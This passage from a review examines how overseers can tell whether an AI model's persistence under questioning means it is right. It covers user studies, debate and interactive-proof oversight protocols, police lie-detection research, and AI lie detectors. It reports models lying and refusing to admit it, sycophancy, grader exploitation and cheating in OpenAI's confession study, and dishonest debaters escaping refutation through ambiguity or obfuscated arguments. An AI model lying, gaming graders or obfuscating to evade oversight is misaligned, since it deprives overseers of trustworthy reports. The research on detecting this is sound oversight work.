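People therefore caught about a fifth of the model's 192 mistakes through skilled questioning. This is encouraging, since most of them knew little about the subjects and had only the model to ask. But it doesn't show that a contradiction is a reliable sign of a mistake, because the analysis left out the conversations in which the model was right. People also rejected 103 right answers, and the same technique may have led them to reject some of these.

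The results also don't show why people accepted the other 120 wrong answers. Their questions may have been too weak to expose the errors, or they may have seen the model contradict itself and trusted it anyway. Raters who didn't know the right answers could settle this by marking every contradiction in the transcripts. If contradictions were more common when the model was wrong, people were misreading them, but if they were equally common either way, the questions were too weak.

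The researchers also showed half of the participants two model-written arguments, one for each answer, before the questioning began. These participants moved less towards the model's answer (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60) and were right more often when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

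To decide who had earned the bonus, the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each person's questioning on 72 new questions. Imitating one participant, who had held unusually long conversations, raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. This was the best of 192 results, so luck may partly explain it. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges mainly gave the model more chances to correct itself, much as step-by-step reasoning does.

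They expect looking for contradictions to work less well on stronger models. A model that lies skillfully can stay consistent, and so can one whose false beliefs are consistent with each other. If later models contradict themselves less, people who learned to trust consistency in older ones will give it too much weight.

### Checks that can't fail

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with online research. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on much the same subjects, over several weeks. GPT-4's answers were again right three times in four. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and argument, then had about 20 minutes to check the answer online without using any AI system.

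After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. People may have become surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

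One of the questions, for example, asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing in a single word, better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 began its argument by explaining that the opening words of both meant "At the funeral, I". Someone could look those words up, find that GPT-4 was right about them, and feel reassured. But the words were the same in both sentences, so the check had a likelihood ratio of 1 and couldn't favour either one, just as a challenge that every answer survives can't favour any of them.

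GPT-4 itself suggested that check. Half of the freelancers received a list of research questions it had written to help people test its answer, including one about the opening words and others directly about the word that differed. Experts judged that only about 40% of all the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. The freelancers who received them did no better overall (73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't).

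Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which online searches mislead people. Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they too were right 73% of the time. But their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer first may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

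### Long conversations and lower accuracy

The research that led to these studies had more encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Participants said that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on MMLU, the test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, and the odds fell by 15% per message. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On a test of reading comprehension, conversation length made no difference.

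This doesn't mean that questioning the model made people wrong, because they probably asked more when a question was hard or the first reply seemed doubtful, and they would have done badly on those questions anyway. But it weakens the claim that cross-examination explained their success. They could have beaten the model by using their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy needs no skill at judging the model's replies, and it will stop working once the model knows everything its overseers know.

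A long conversation is probably a warning sign. An overseer may have asked ten questions rather than two because something seemed wrong, even though surviving more questions may make the answer feel safer. But in Recchia and colleagues' first study, short conversations did not predict higher accuracy.

### Firmness and trust

People may also trust an assistant more or less because it stands by its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Several recent experiments are relevant, but none had an assistant defend or abandon a factual answer and then measured how much people trusted it.

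The closest study is Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025). They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced overview. One version then shifted towards the user's opinion, and another stayed balanced. Either version could be neutral in tone or full of praise.

The chatbot's tone affected whether people trusted it more for keeping its position or for shifting to theirs. When it praised them, they found it more authentic if it kept its position (4.0 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.6 if it shifted). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it shifted to their view (4.1, compared with 3.7 if it didn't). In both cases, trust tended to rise with perceived authenticity. People seem to have become suspicious when flattery and agreement came together, but to have taken a neutral chatbot's shift as sincere, even though it had been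 instructed to agree.

In other studies, people preferred agreement. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more moral. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an average trust rating of 3.73 to an assistant with an "objective" persona and 4.26 to the ordinary version, which was rather sycophantic.

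An overseer who already has an opinion may give persistence too little weight, because a model that holds firm is disagreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, one participant had a mistaken theory about a machine-learning task and rated the chatbot as unreliable when it wouldn't accept the theory. Most people in the study didn't notice how sycophantic their chatbot was. Some blamed its poor replies on their own questions.

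People can also fault a model for either backing down or holding firm. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), one person distrusted a chatbot that argued against them because it gave up its opinion after a single question, while three others found the same kind of chatbot pushy or rigid. These few comments concern matters of opinion, but they suggest that people don't share a rule for interpreting a model's firmness.

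An overseer with no opinion of their own runs the opposite risk, since a firm defense may be all they have to judge by. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. It argued more intensely the more they challenged its recommendation. It first supplied more statistics, and when they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion.

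Someone who asks a model to check its answer and gets a page of figures may think it has done the check. But the study doesn't show how often the consultants were wrong to accept the result. Stephen Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. Without a correct answer, nobody can say whether GPT-4 defended good recommendations more often than bad ones.

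### Learning whom to trust

With enough experience, overseers might learn how much weight a model's arguments deserve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles about science, logic and probability. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. The fifth conversation measured how much participants had come to rely on it.

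When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which advisers were reliable. Advisers that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers that had always been wrong 21%. When participants didn't see the correct answers, they learned nothing about an adviser's reliability from four conversations in which it was wrong every time. Such advisers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for advisers that had always been right.

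These advisers argued for their assigned answers whether or not they were true, so their willingness to defend an answer was no evidence for it. Some false answers were hard to defend coherently, which could have helped people spot them. But the advisers were more persuasive when arguing for true answers only if participants had been very confident of their own answers beforehand. Flattery was the tactic most strongly linked with success.

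Most overseers are in the position of the people who never saw the answers. They may question a model every day for a year and come to feel that they can tell when it is right, but unless someone checks the answers they accepted, they won't learn which ones were wrong. An organization could give its reviewers this feedback by mixing questions with known answers into their work, then showing them which answers that survived their questioning were wrong.

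## What theory says about questioning a more capable system

An overseer who never sees the right answers can't learn from experience how often wrong answers survive questioning. But for some kinds of questioning, mathematicians can prove an upper limit on that rate that holds whatever the model replies.

The results come from the study of *interactive proofs*, which began in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* that may be lying. The questioning must be designed so that the prover can convince the verifier of a true claim but will, with high probability, fail to convince it of a false one, however cleverly it answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) applies the idea to AI, with a model as the prover and a person as the verifier.

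Suppose a wine taster claims that two bottles hold different wines, and the host can't taste any difference. The host secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours from it, and asks the taster which bottle it was. They repeat this ten times. If the wines differ, a good taster is always right. If they are the same, the taster can only guess, and the chance of ten correct answers is 1 in 1,024. Passing the test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favor of a difference, and the host can be confident that the wines differ without being able to taste it.

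This test is severe no matter who the taster is. The coin tosses are independent, unlike repeated rounds of "Are you sure?", and a taster who sincerely believes a false claim fails as often as one who is lying.

### Claims that depend on human judgment

A single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to a very large class of mathematical problems, but the standard methods need the whole computation written out in mathematical form. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where deciding whether each passage is correct takes human judgment. Nobody can write that judgment out as a formula, so the theory treats it as a black box that the verifier can consult but not look inside, and each consultation takes human effort.

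No efficient method works for every claim of this kind. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the judgments changed.

Suppose a conclusion can withstand errors in up to 10% of the judgments behind it. If a model reports a false conclusion, more than 10% of the judgments it reports must be wrong. A person who checks 44 of them at random has a 99% chance of finding an error, whether the model made a thousand judgments or a million. This works only if the model commits to all its judgments before it learns which ones the person will check. If it makes them up when asked, it can adjust each one to fit the question.

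### Two suspects questioned apart

Police deal with the same problem by questioning suspects separately. Two suspects might say they spent an evening together at ten places. Receipts show when they were at the first and the last, and the detective knows how long each of the nine journeys takes. The alibi is false, and no timetable could fit all nine journeys between those two times.

If a detective asks one suspect when they left one place and when they reached the next, the suspect can give departure and arrival times that fit together. If the detective asks about either time again, the suspect repeats it.

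With two suspects in separate rooms, the detective asks the first for the times at both ends of a randomly chosen journey and the second for the time at only one end, also chosen at random. Whatever times the second suspect would give, at least one of the nine journeys won't fit them, and the detective has at least a 1 in 9 chance of choosing such a journey. The first suspect must then either give the same impossible times or give at least one that differs from the second suspect's, and the detective has at least an even chance of asking the second suspect about a time that differs. Each round therefore has at least a 1 in 18 chance of exposing the lie, and after about 80 rounds the chance that it remains undetected is at most about 1%.

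With ten places, the detective could ask one suspect for the whole timetable. The method becomes valuable when the story is far too long for anyone to read, because the detective still hears only three clock times per round. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) describes the general form of this check, which uses the second prover's answer to test whether both provers are answering from one fixed story. In theory, two separated provers can convince a verifier of claims whose full proofs are exponentially long, which is believed to be far more than one prover can do.

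### Copies that can't compare notes

An overseer may be able to use one model instead of two. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes that a single prover can replace several if it has no memory, so that each answer is independent of earlier questions. A developer can meet that condition by saving a model's state and restoring it before each question.

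*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* builds a proof system on this. After the model works out its judgments, the verifier returns it to that point before each question, so it never sees the other questions and can't adapt its answer to them. In a test with a simple image classifier, the verifier checked about 80 of up to 67 million judgments, and a false claim had less than a one in a trillion chance of passing. The test shows that the method runs, but it doesn't show that the method is useful, because the task was only a majority vote, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling without a prover.

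Agreement between isolated copies is stronger evidence than repetition within one conversation, but how much stronger depends on why the model is wrong. Suppose isolated copies agree 90% of the time when an answer is right. If the model's wrong answers are made up afresh each time, copies might agree on only 10% of them, and agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the wrong answers come from a misconception that every copy shares, copies agree on them 90% of the time too, and the ratio is 1. If half the wrong answers are of each kind, copies agree on 50% of them, and the ratio is 1.8.

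A shared incentive, like a shared mistake, can lead copies of a model to give the same false answer. If training rewarded the model for saying it had run its tests, each copy may say so without coordinating with the others. Two suspects questioned separately could also have agreed on a false timetable beforehand. Separating them would keep them from changing it together, but a detective would still need the journey times to show that it was false.

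### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the overseer by having a second, equally capable model challenge the first. The two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so a model that gives a false answer has to defend it against an opponent that may understand the subject far better than the judge does.

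*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. One debater claims nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It must then say how many of them are 10 or below, and it says five. Its opponent disputes that count, so the first debater must split the range again, and it claims two primes from 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds that only 7 is prime, and rejects the original claim. Each round halves the range, so about 30 rounds would reduce even a false count of the primes up to a billion to a claim about a single number.

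Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debate can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Unlike the corresponding result for a single prover, this one still holds when human judgment is a black box. But it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which they say has to be tested in each setting. In their experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Unlike a model that can invent facts, the debaters couldn't fake the pixels they showed the judge.

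A person questioning one model has no opposing model to help them. Zhang and colleagues compare this to *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. In experiments, judges have done worse with a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time than with a debate.

### The cross-examination rule

When Barnes and colleagues tried debate with people, dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by being ambiguous. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the objection.

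Their remedy lets a debater question a copy of its opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If copies give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the idealized theory, this rule extends debate to the same exponentially long proofs that two separated provers can handle.

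The debate rules let a debater ask about ten copies of its opponent the same question and show the judge only one of the replies. If each copy of an honest opponent had a 5% chance of a careless slip, the chance of at least one slip in ten replies would be about 40%. A judge who sees one contradiction should therefore ask how many copies the debater questioned.

Barnes and colleagues also worry that the rule could make training unstable, because it rewards a model for being unpredictable to copies of its opponent while staying consistent with copies of itself.

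### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination doesn't help when the debater defending a wrong answer doesn't know where its own error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Some encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring such numbers, but a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors.

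A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but not which, so it has to choose one at random to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor, and the honest debater has to guess again. After many rounds, the judge almost certainly ends up checking a range that has no factor, and the false claim survives. Isolated copies of the dishonest debater would give consistent answers throughout.

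The judge can't reject every argument like this, because a sound argument may also be long and face an opponent who insists that it contains an error somewhere. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 at random. A sound argument always passes the check, and one with a single fatal error passes 98% of the time, so passing gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 in favor of soundness.

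Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worry more that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In an earlier debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. One argument's conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, so Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

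One possible solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

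Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the second debater's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones. The *estimator* only has to say how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim and continues this way until a person can judge directly.

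In the RSA example, suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator can be sure that the whole claim is false while giving each range a 90% chance of being empty. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can only pick an estimate to dispute at random. The range it picks is probably empty, which means the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, the error is about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so it gets almost no reward for obfuscation.

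The protocol also rejects some right answers. An honest prover is guaranteed a way to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed. If only 50 of 99 studies do, one error is enough. The protocol can reject an argument like the second even when it is correct, much as harsh challenges make models abandon right answers.

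The proof also assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim in its argument, and it limits errors on average, not on each question. The estimator may also need far more computation, since the proof's bound grows more than eightfold with each additional part in a step. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages. In its protocol, the second debater first checks whether the first debater's argument is too fragile, and if so, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the first debater falsely reports that two-thirds of the studies support a claim, at least a quarter of the studies it counts as support must be wrong, so a random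 pick finds a wrong one at least 25% of the time. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

That chance applies at every level of the argument. With five levels, one debate has a guaranteed chance of only 1 in 1,024 of exposing a false answer, so surviving it guarantees a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of exposure would take about 4,700 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better.

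### Assumptions that real overseers don't meet

An overseer in an ordinary chat usually asks whatever occurs to them, rather than choosing questions at random from a fixed list of checkable claims, and the model has already seen the whole conversation when they ask. The theory puts no limit on how often a wrong answer will survive this kind of questioning.

Isolation between questionings is also easy to lose. The guarantee in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* fails if the model can use any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A coding agent that keeps notes in a file, or a chatbot that remembers past conversations, could carry its earlier answers into the next questioning.

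All these protocols rely on a person to judge something correctly. Robust and stable arguments can tolerate scattered mistakes, but if every reviewer shares the same misconception, checking more judgments won't reveal it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

Some correct answers have no argument that a person could check. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often rely on intuitions built up from many examples, and a model may do the same. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes research on overseeing stronger systems for generally assuming that a solution can be certified, and argues that this research should put learning at its center.

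Debate also assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is honest. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. An overseer with only one model has to act as its opponent without knowing what a second model would know.

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge about other things. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can influence the judge's beliefs beyond the question at hand by choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them. In the protocol the paper analyzes, small biases in a debater's reports don't affect its chance of winning, but the information those biases convey can build up over many rounds.

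## Questioning methods that rely on evidence instead of pressure

An overseer with a single chat window can't run those protocols, but one idea behind them also works in an ordinary interview. The questioner asks about something they can check before the person or model being questioned knows they can check it. Psychologists have tested this on people since the mid-2000s, and researchers have more recently tried related methods on language models.

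### Letting the suspect commit first

Police interrogators often start by telling the suspect what evidence they have, and some interrogation manuals recommend it. But a guilty suspect who hears about fingerprints on a briefcase can make up an innocent reason for having touched it.

In the *strategic use of evidence*, the interviewer first asks for a free account, then asks specific questions that bear on the evidence without revealing it, and discloses the evidence only at the end. If the evidence places a suspect in a shop, an innocent suspect usually mentions being there, while a guilty one tends to leave the visit out or deny it, which contradicts a fact the interviewer already has.

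The interviewer therefore doesn't need to make anyone back down. A guilty suspect who keeps insisting that he never entered the shop only makes the contradiction clearer.

Swedish psychologists published the best-known test in 2006. They gave half of 82 police trainees about three hours of training in the method, and each trainee then interviewed a mock suspect who was either guilty or innocent of a staged crime. The reported percentages imply that the trained interviewers believed 17 of 20 truthful suspects and only 3 of 21 liars, a likelihood ratio of about 6. The untrained ones believed 12 of 21 truthful suspects and 9 of 20 liars, a ratio of about 1.3. Long experience doesn't seem to replace the training. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 30 detectives with an average of almost 22 years in the police questioned suspects however they liked and judged 57% of them correctly, which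 was not reliably better than chance.

Later results are less dramatic. In a similar experiment with 59 American law enforcement officers, those with the training were right 65% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of eight studies in which liars' and truth tellers' statements differed by 1.06 standard deviations in how well they fitted the evidence. If both groups form bell curves of equal width, an interviewer who used only this cue and faced equal numbers of liars and truth tellers could be right at most about 70% of the time, which is closer to the American result than to the Swedish one.

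Even that figure may be too high. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) confirms that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually, but warns that small studies may have inflated some of the effects. A newer experiment, *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024), again found more contradictions with late disclosure.

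In gradual disclosure, the interviewer reveals evidence vaguely at first, then more precisely. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer first says there is information that the suspect recently visited the central station. The interviewer later reveals that a camera filmed the suspect collecting a package there, and at what time. A liar may admit the visit, then change the story as each new detail comes out.

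The method depends on the evidence being true. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research linking fabricated evidence to confessions by innocent suspects. An evaluator who invents a log file to see whether a model will admit to something also risks getting a false confession, because models often give up right answers when a confident user challenges them.

### Questions a liar hasn't rehearsed

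An interviewer with no evidence can ask questions the suspect didn't expect. Liars prepare answers but can't anticipate every question, while a truthful person can answer from memory.

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested unexpected questions on pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together or were pretending they had. Interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs' answers matched as well as truthful pairs' on predictable questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, but less well on unexpected ones, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, answers to the unexpected questions correctly classified 60 to 80% of the pairs.

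The method has done worse when one interviewer has to judge one person on the spot. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, sent 60 students across a university campus to collect boxes. Another 60 had five minutes with a map to prepare a false story that they had done the same. All 120 were promised £5 for convincing the interviewer. With predictable questions, interviewers believed 75% of the truth tellers and 80% of the liars. With questions about planning, they believed 60% of both. Questions about layout and timing gave the best result, with interviewers believing 75% of the truth tellers and 45% of the liars (a ratio of about 1.7), but with only 20 people in each group this was not reliably better than chance.

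The liars found the interviews harder than the truth tellers did, but unexpected questions increased the difficulty about equally for both groups. This counts against the theory that such questions burden only liars.

Other people who later read the transcripts judged them more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, so the replies may have contained information that the interviewers missed. *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with children in which liars and truth tellers differed in how willing they were to answer unexpected questions, but adults who watched them did no better at spotting the liars.

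Questioning may sometimes reveal no difference between liars and truth-tellers. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, had 38 students plan to install a virus on a university computer and use a cover story about installing presentation software. Another 39 actually planned to install the software. Someone posing as an IT employee stopped and questioned them all. The two groups' answers were equally detailed and plausible, even to the unexpected questions.

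Pooled estimates of accuracy have fallen as researchers have examined them more closely. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis, reported 71% accuracy for a family of techniques that includes unexpected questions. Levine and colleagues objected that this figure mixed human judgments (62% accurate) with statistical classifications of the transcripts (78%). *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) covered only human observers and found 60% accuracy, or 55% after correcting for bias. Observers who knew which signs to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. That difference may also be inflated, because unsuccessful studies are less likely to be published.

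| Trial | With the method | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Police trainees, evidence withheld | 85% | 56% |
| American officers, evidence withheld | 65% | 43% |
| Parkhouse and Ormerod, layout and timing questions | 65% | 48% |
| Mac Giolla and Luke, observers in pooled studies | 60% | 48% |

Three of these comparison groups scored below the 50% expected from chance. Measured against chance, the American officers gained 15 percentage points from their training instead of 22.

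Evaluators have less reason to think unexpected questions will work on models than on people. Someone who really ate at a restaurant can remember where the door was, but a model may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning, as happened with o3 when users asked about a prime number it had given them. An honest model might then have to make up an answer, just as a lying one would.

Comparing an account with a record doesn't depend on memory in this way. An evaluator who has a coding agent's log could ask the agent which tests it ran and what they returned, and open the log only after it has answered. *Verbal Lie Detection* also describes a variant for interviewers who have no records yet, which is to ask people to include details that someone could check. Truth tellers then provide considerably more of these details than liars (by 0.8 standard deviations). An overseer would have to check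 the details a model gives, since the model can invent a file name or a reference as easily as anything else.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tested a stranger kind of unexpected question. They produced most of the lies by telling GPT-3.5 to lie, and counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. The model stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-ups, and when asked "Did you just lie?", it never admitted lying.

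They therefore asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. Some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), some were about lying in general, and some had no right answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no. Before each question, they reset the conversation to just after the suspected lie. A simple statistical model then learned which patterns of answers tended to follow lies. It separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, even on new topics.

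The detector did worse when GPT-3.5 had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. In 52 role-plays, the model was, for example, a pet-shop salesperson with a quota to meet and an unhealthy breed of dog to sell. The detector scored 0.76 (0.5 is chance). It scored 0.53 with only the factual questions, because a model that lies to sell a dog still answers those truthfully. When GPT-3.5 had agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the detector scored 0.42, worse than chance, but 0.74 when it used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers.

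The detector also doesn't catch honest mistakes. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's right answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated a lie as unlikely. They couldn't explain why the meaningless questions worked, and GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

### Testing lie detectors on models that may not be lying

Ren and colleagues found in March 2025 that most leading models often lied under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that few results on the same test have been published for newer models.

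In November 2025, Anthropic studied ways to detect and reduce such lies in five settings where models made statements they believed to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of that work, reports that simple methods worked best. Asking a model in a separate exchange to classify its own statements distinguished lies from honest statements with scores of 0.82 to 0.88, even in models trained to lie. General training in honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. A lying model may therefore admit in a separate exchange what it would deny in the original one. However, these models lied because of how researchers had set them up, and a model protecting a goal of its own might lie in both exchanges.

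A model trained to say false things may not be lying. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe the claim or repeat it as a reflex, so a detector that finds no lie may be right. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this makes many earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 test models and used the models' written reasoning to check that the models believed the opposite of what they said. According to a post on the study, also called *Did you lie?*, most of the seven existing families of test models that the researchers surveyed showed only limited evidence of believing that their statements were false.

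Detectors also have trouble with kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. On new kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only been given instructions for spotting lies, and larger models with instructions often did better. According to *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026), a summary by the software company ZenML, the lies came from 12 settings, and the detectors scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. An evaluator worried about a particular motive should therefore test a detector on lies with that motive.

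### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to question a model without challenging it. After the model answers, it is asked for a *confession*, a second output that lists what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did so, and where the model was unsure. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the answer's reward. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can report itself and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

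In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted, but some of the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it acknowledged that the letter broke the rule.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke cheating, scheming and other misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not just of the bad ones. If the model misbehaved in half of its answers, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, and a missing confession would be at most 11 times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one. If it misbehaved in a tenth of its answers, it failed to confess 44% of its violations, and a missing confession would be at most 2.3 times as likely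 after a good answer.

OpenAI also gave the model a reason to cheat by training both its answers and its confessions with a weak grader that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the grader, its answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. Admitting the cheating was apparently easier than inventing a story that would satisfy the grader.

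This is encouraging, but the model could gain from cheating and lost nothing by confessing. A model trying to finish a task might expect its overseers to stop it if it confesses, whatever reward it received in training. Almost all missed violations happened when the model was confused or didn't realize it had made a mistake, so a confession that reports no violations is weak evidence that an answer is right. Evaluators should also count false confessions. Offers of leniency made innocent students more likely to confess to cheating, and rewarding admissions could have a similar effect on a model. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and hasn't used it in large-scale training.

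### A protocol for evaluators

These methods are mainly for catching lies and misconduct. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's persistence is a sign that it is right has to measure it, and the findings so far suggest eight steps:

1. **Record the first answer, and the model's confidence in it, before anyone reacts.** Witnesses' confidence was informative at a properly run first lineup and much less so after feedback. GPT-5.2's initial confidence was also a useful cue on questions where its persistence may not have been.
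2. **Use a challenger who doesn't know which answer the evaluator favors.** Lineup administrators who thought they knew where the culprit was made witnesses more confident without noticing it. If the challenges propose rival answers, some of the rivals to wrong answers should also be wrong, as a real overseer's sometimes will be.
3. **Include questions with known answers, and challenge right and wrong answers in the same words.** The ratio applies only to that model and that challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave up far more right answers after "You are wrong!" than after "Are you sure?"
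4. **Let the model finish its replies.** Qwen3-4B corrected far more of its mistakes when Lee let it write longer replies.
5. **Put the question to fresh copies too.** Pacchiardi and colleagues reset the conversation before each question for a similar reason, to keep one answer from influencing the next. Evaluators should give direct contradictions more weight than missing details. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites a study of witnesses in which details they left out of one account were still 93% accurate, but contradictory details were only 49% accurate. Copies can share a misconception, so their agreement needs its own likelihood ratio.
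6. **Report the cave rate and the correction rate together, with the share of wrong answers that persisted.** A low cave rate may only mean that the model never changes its mind.
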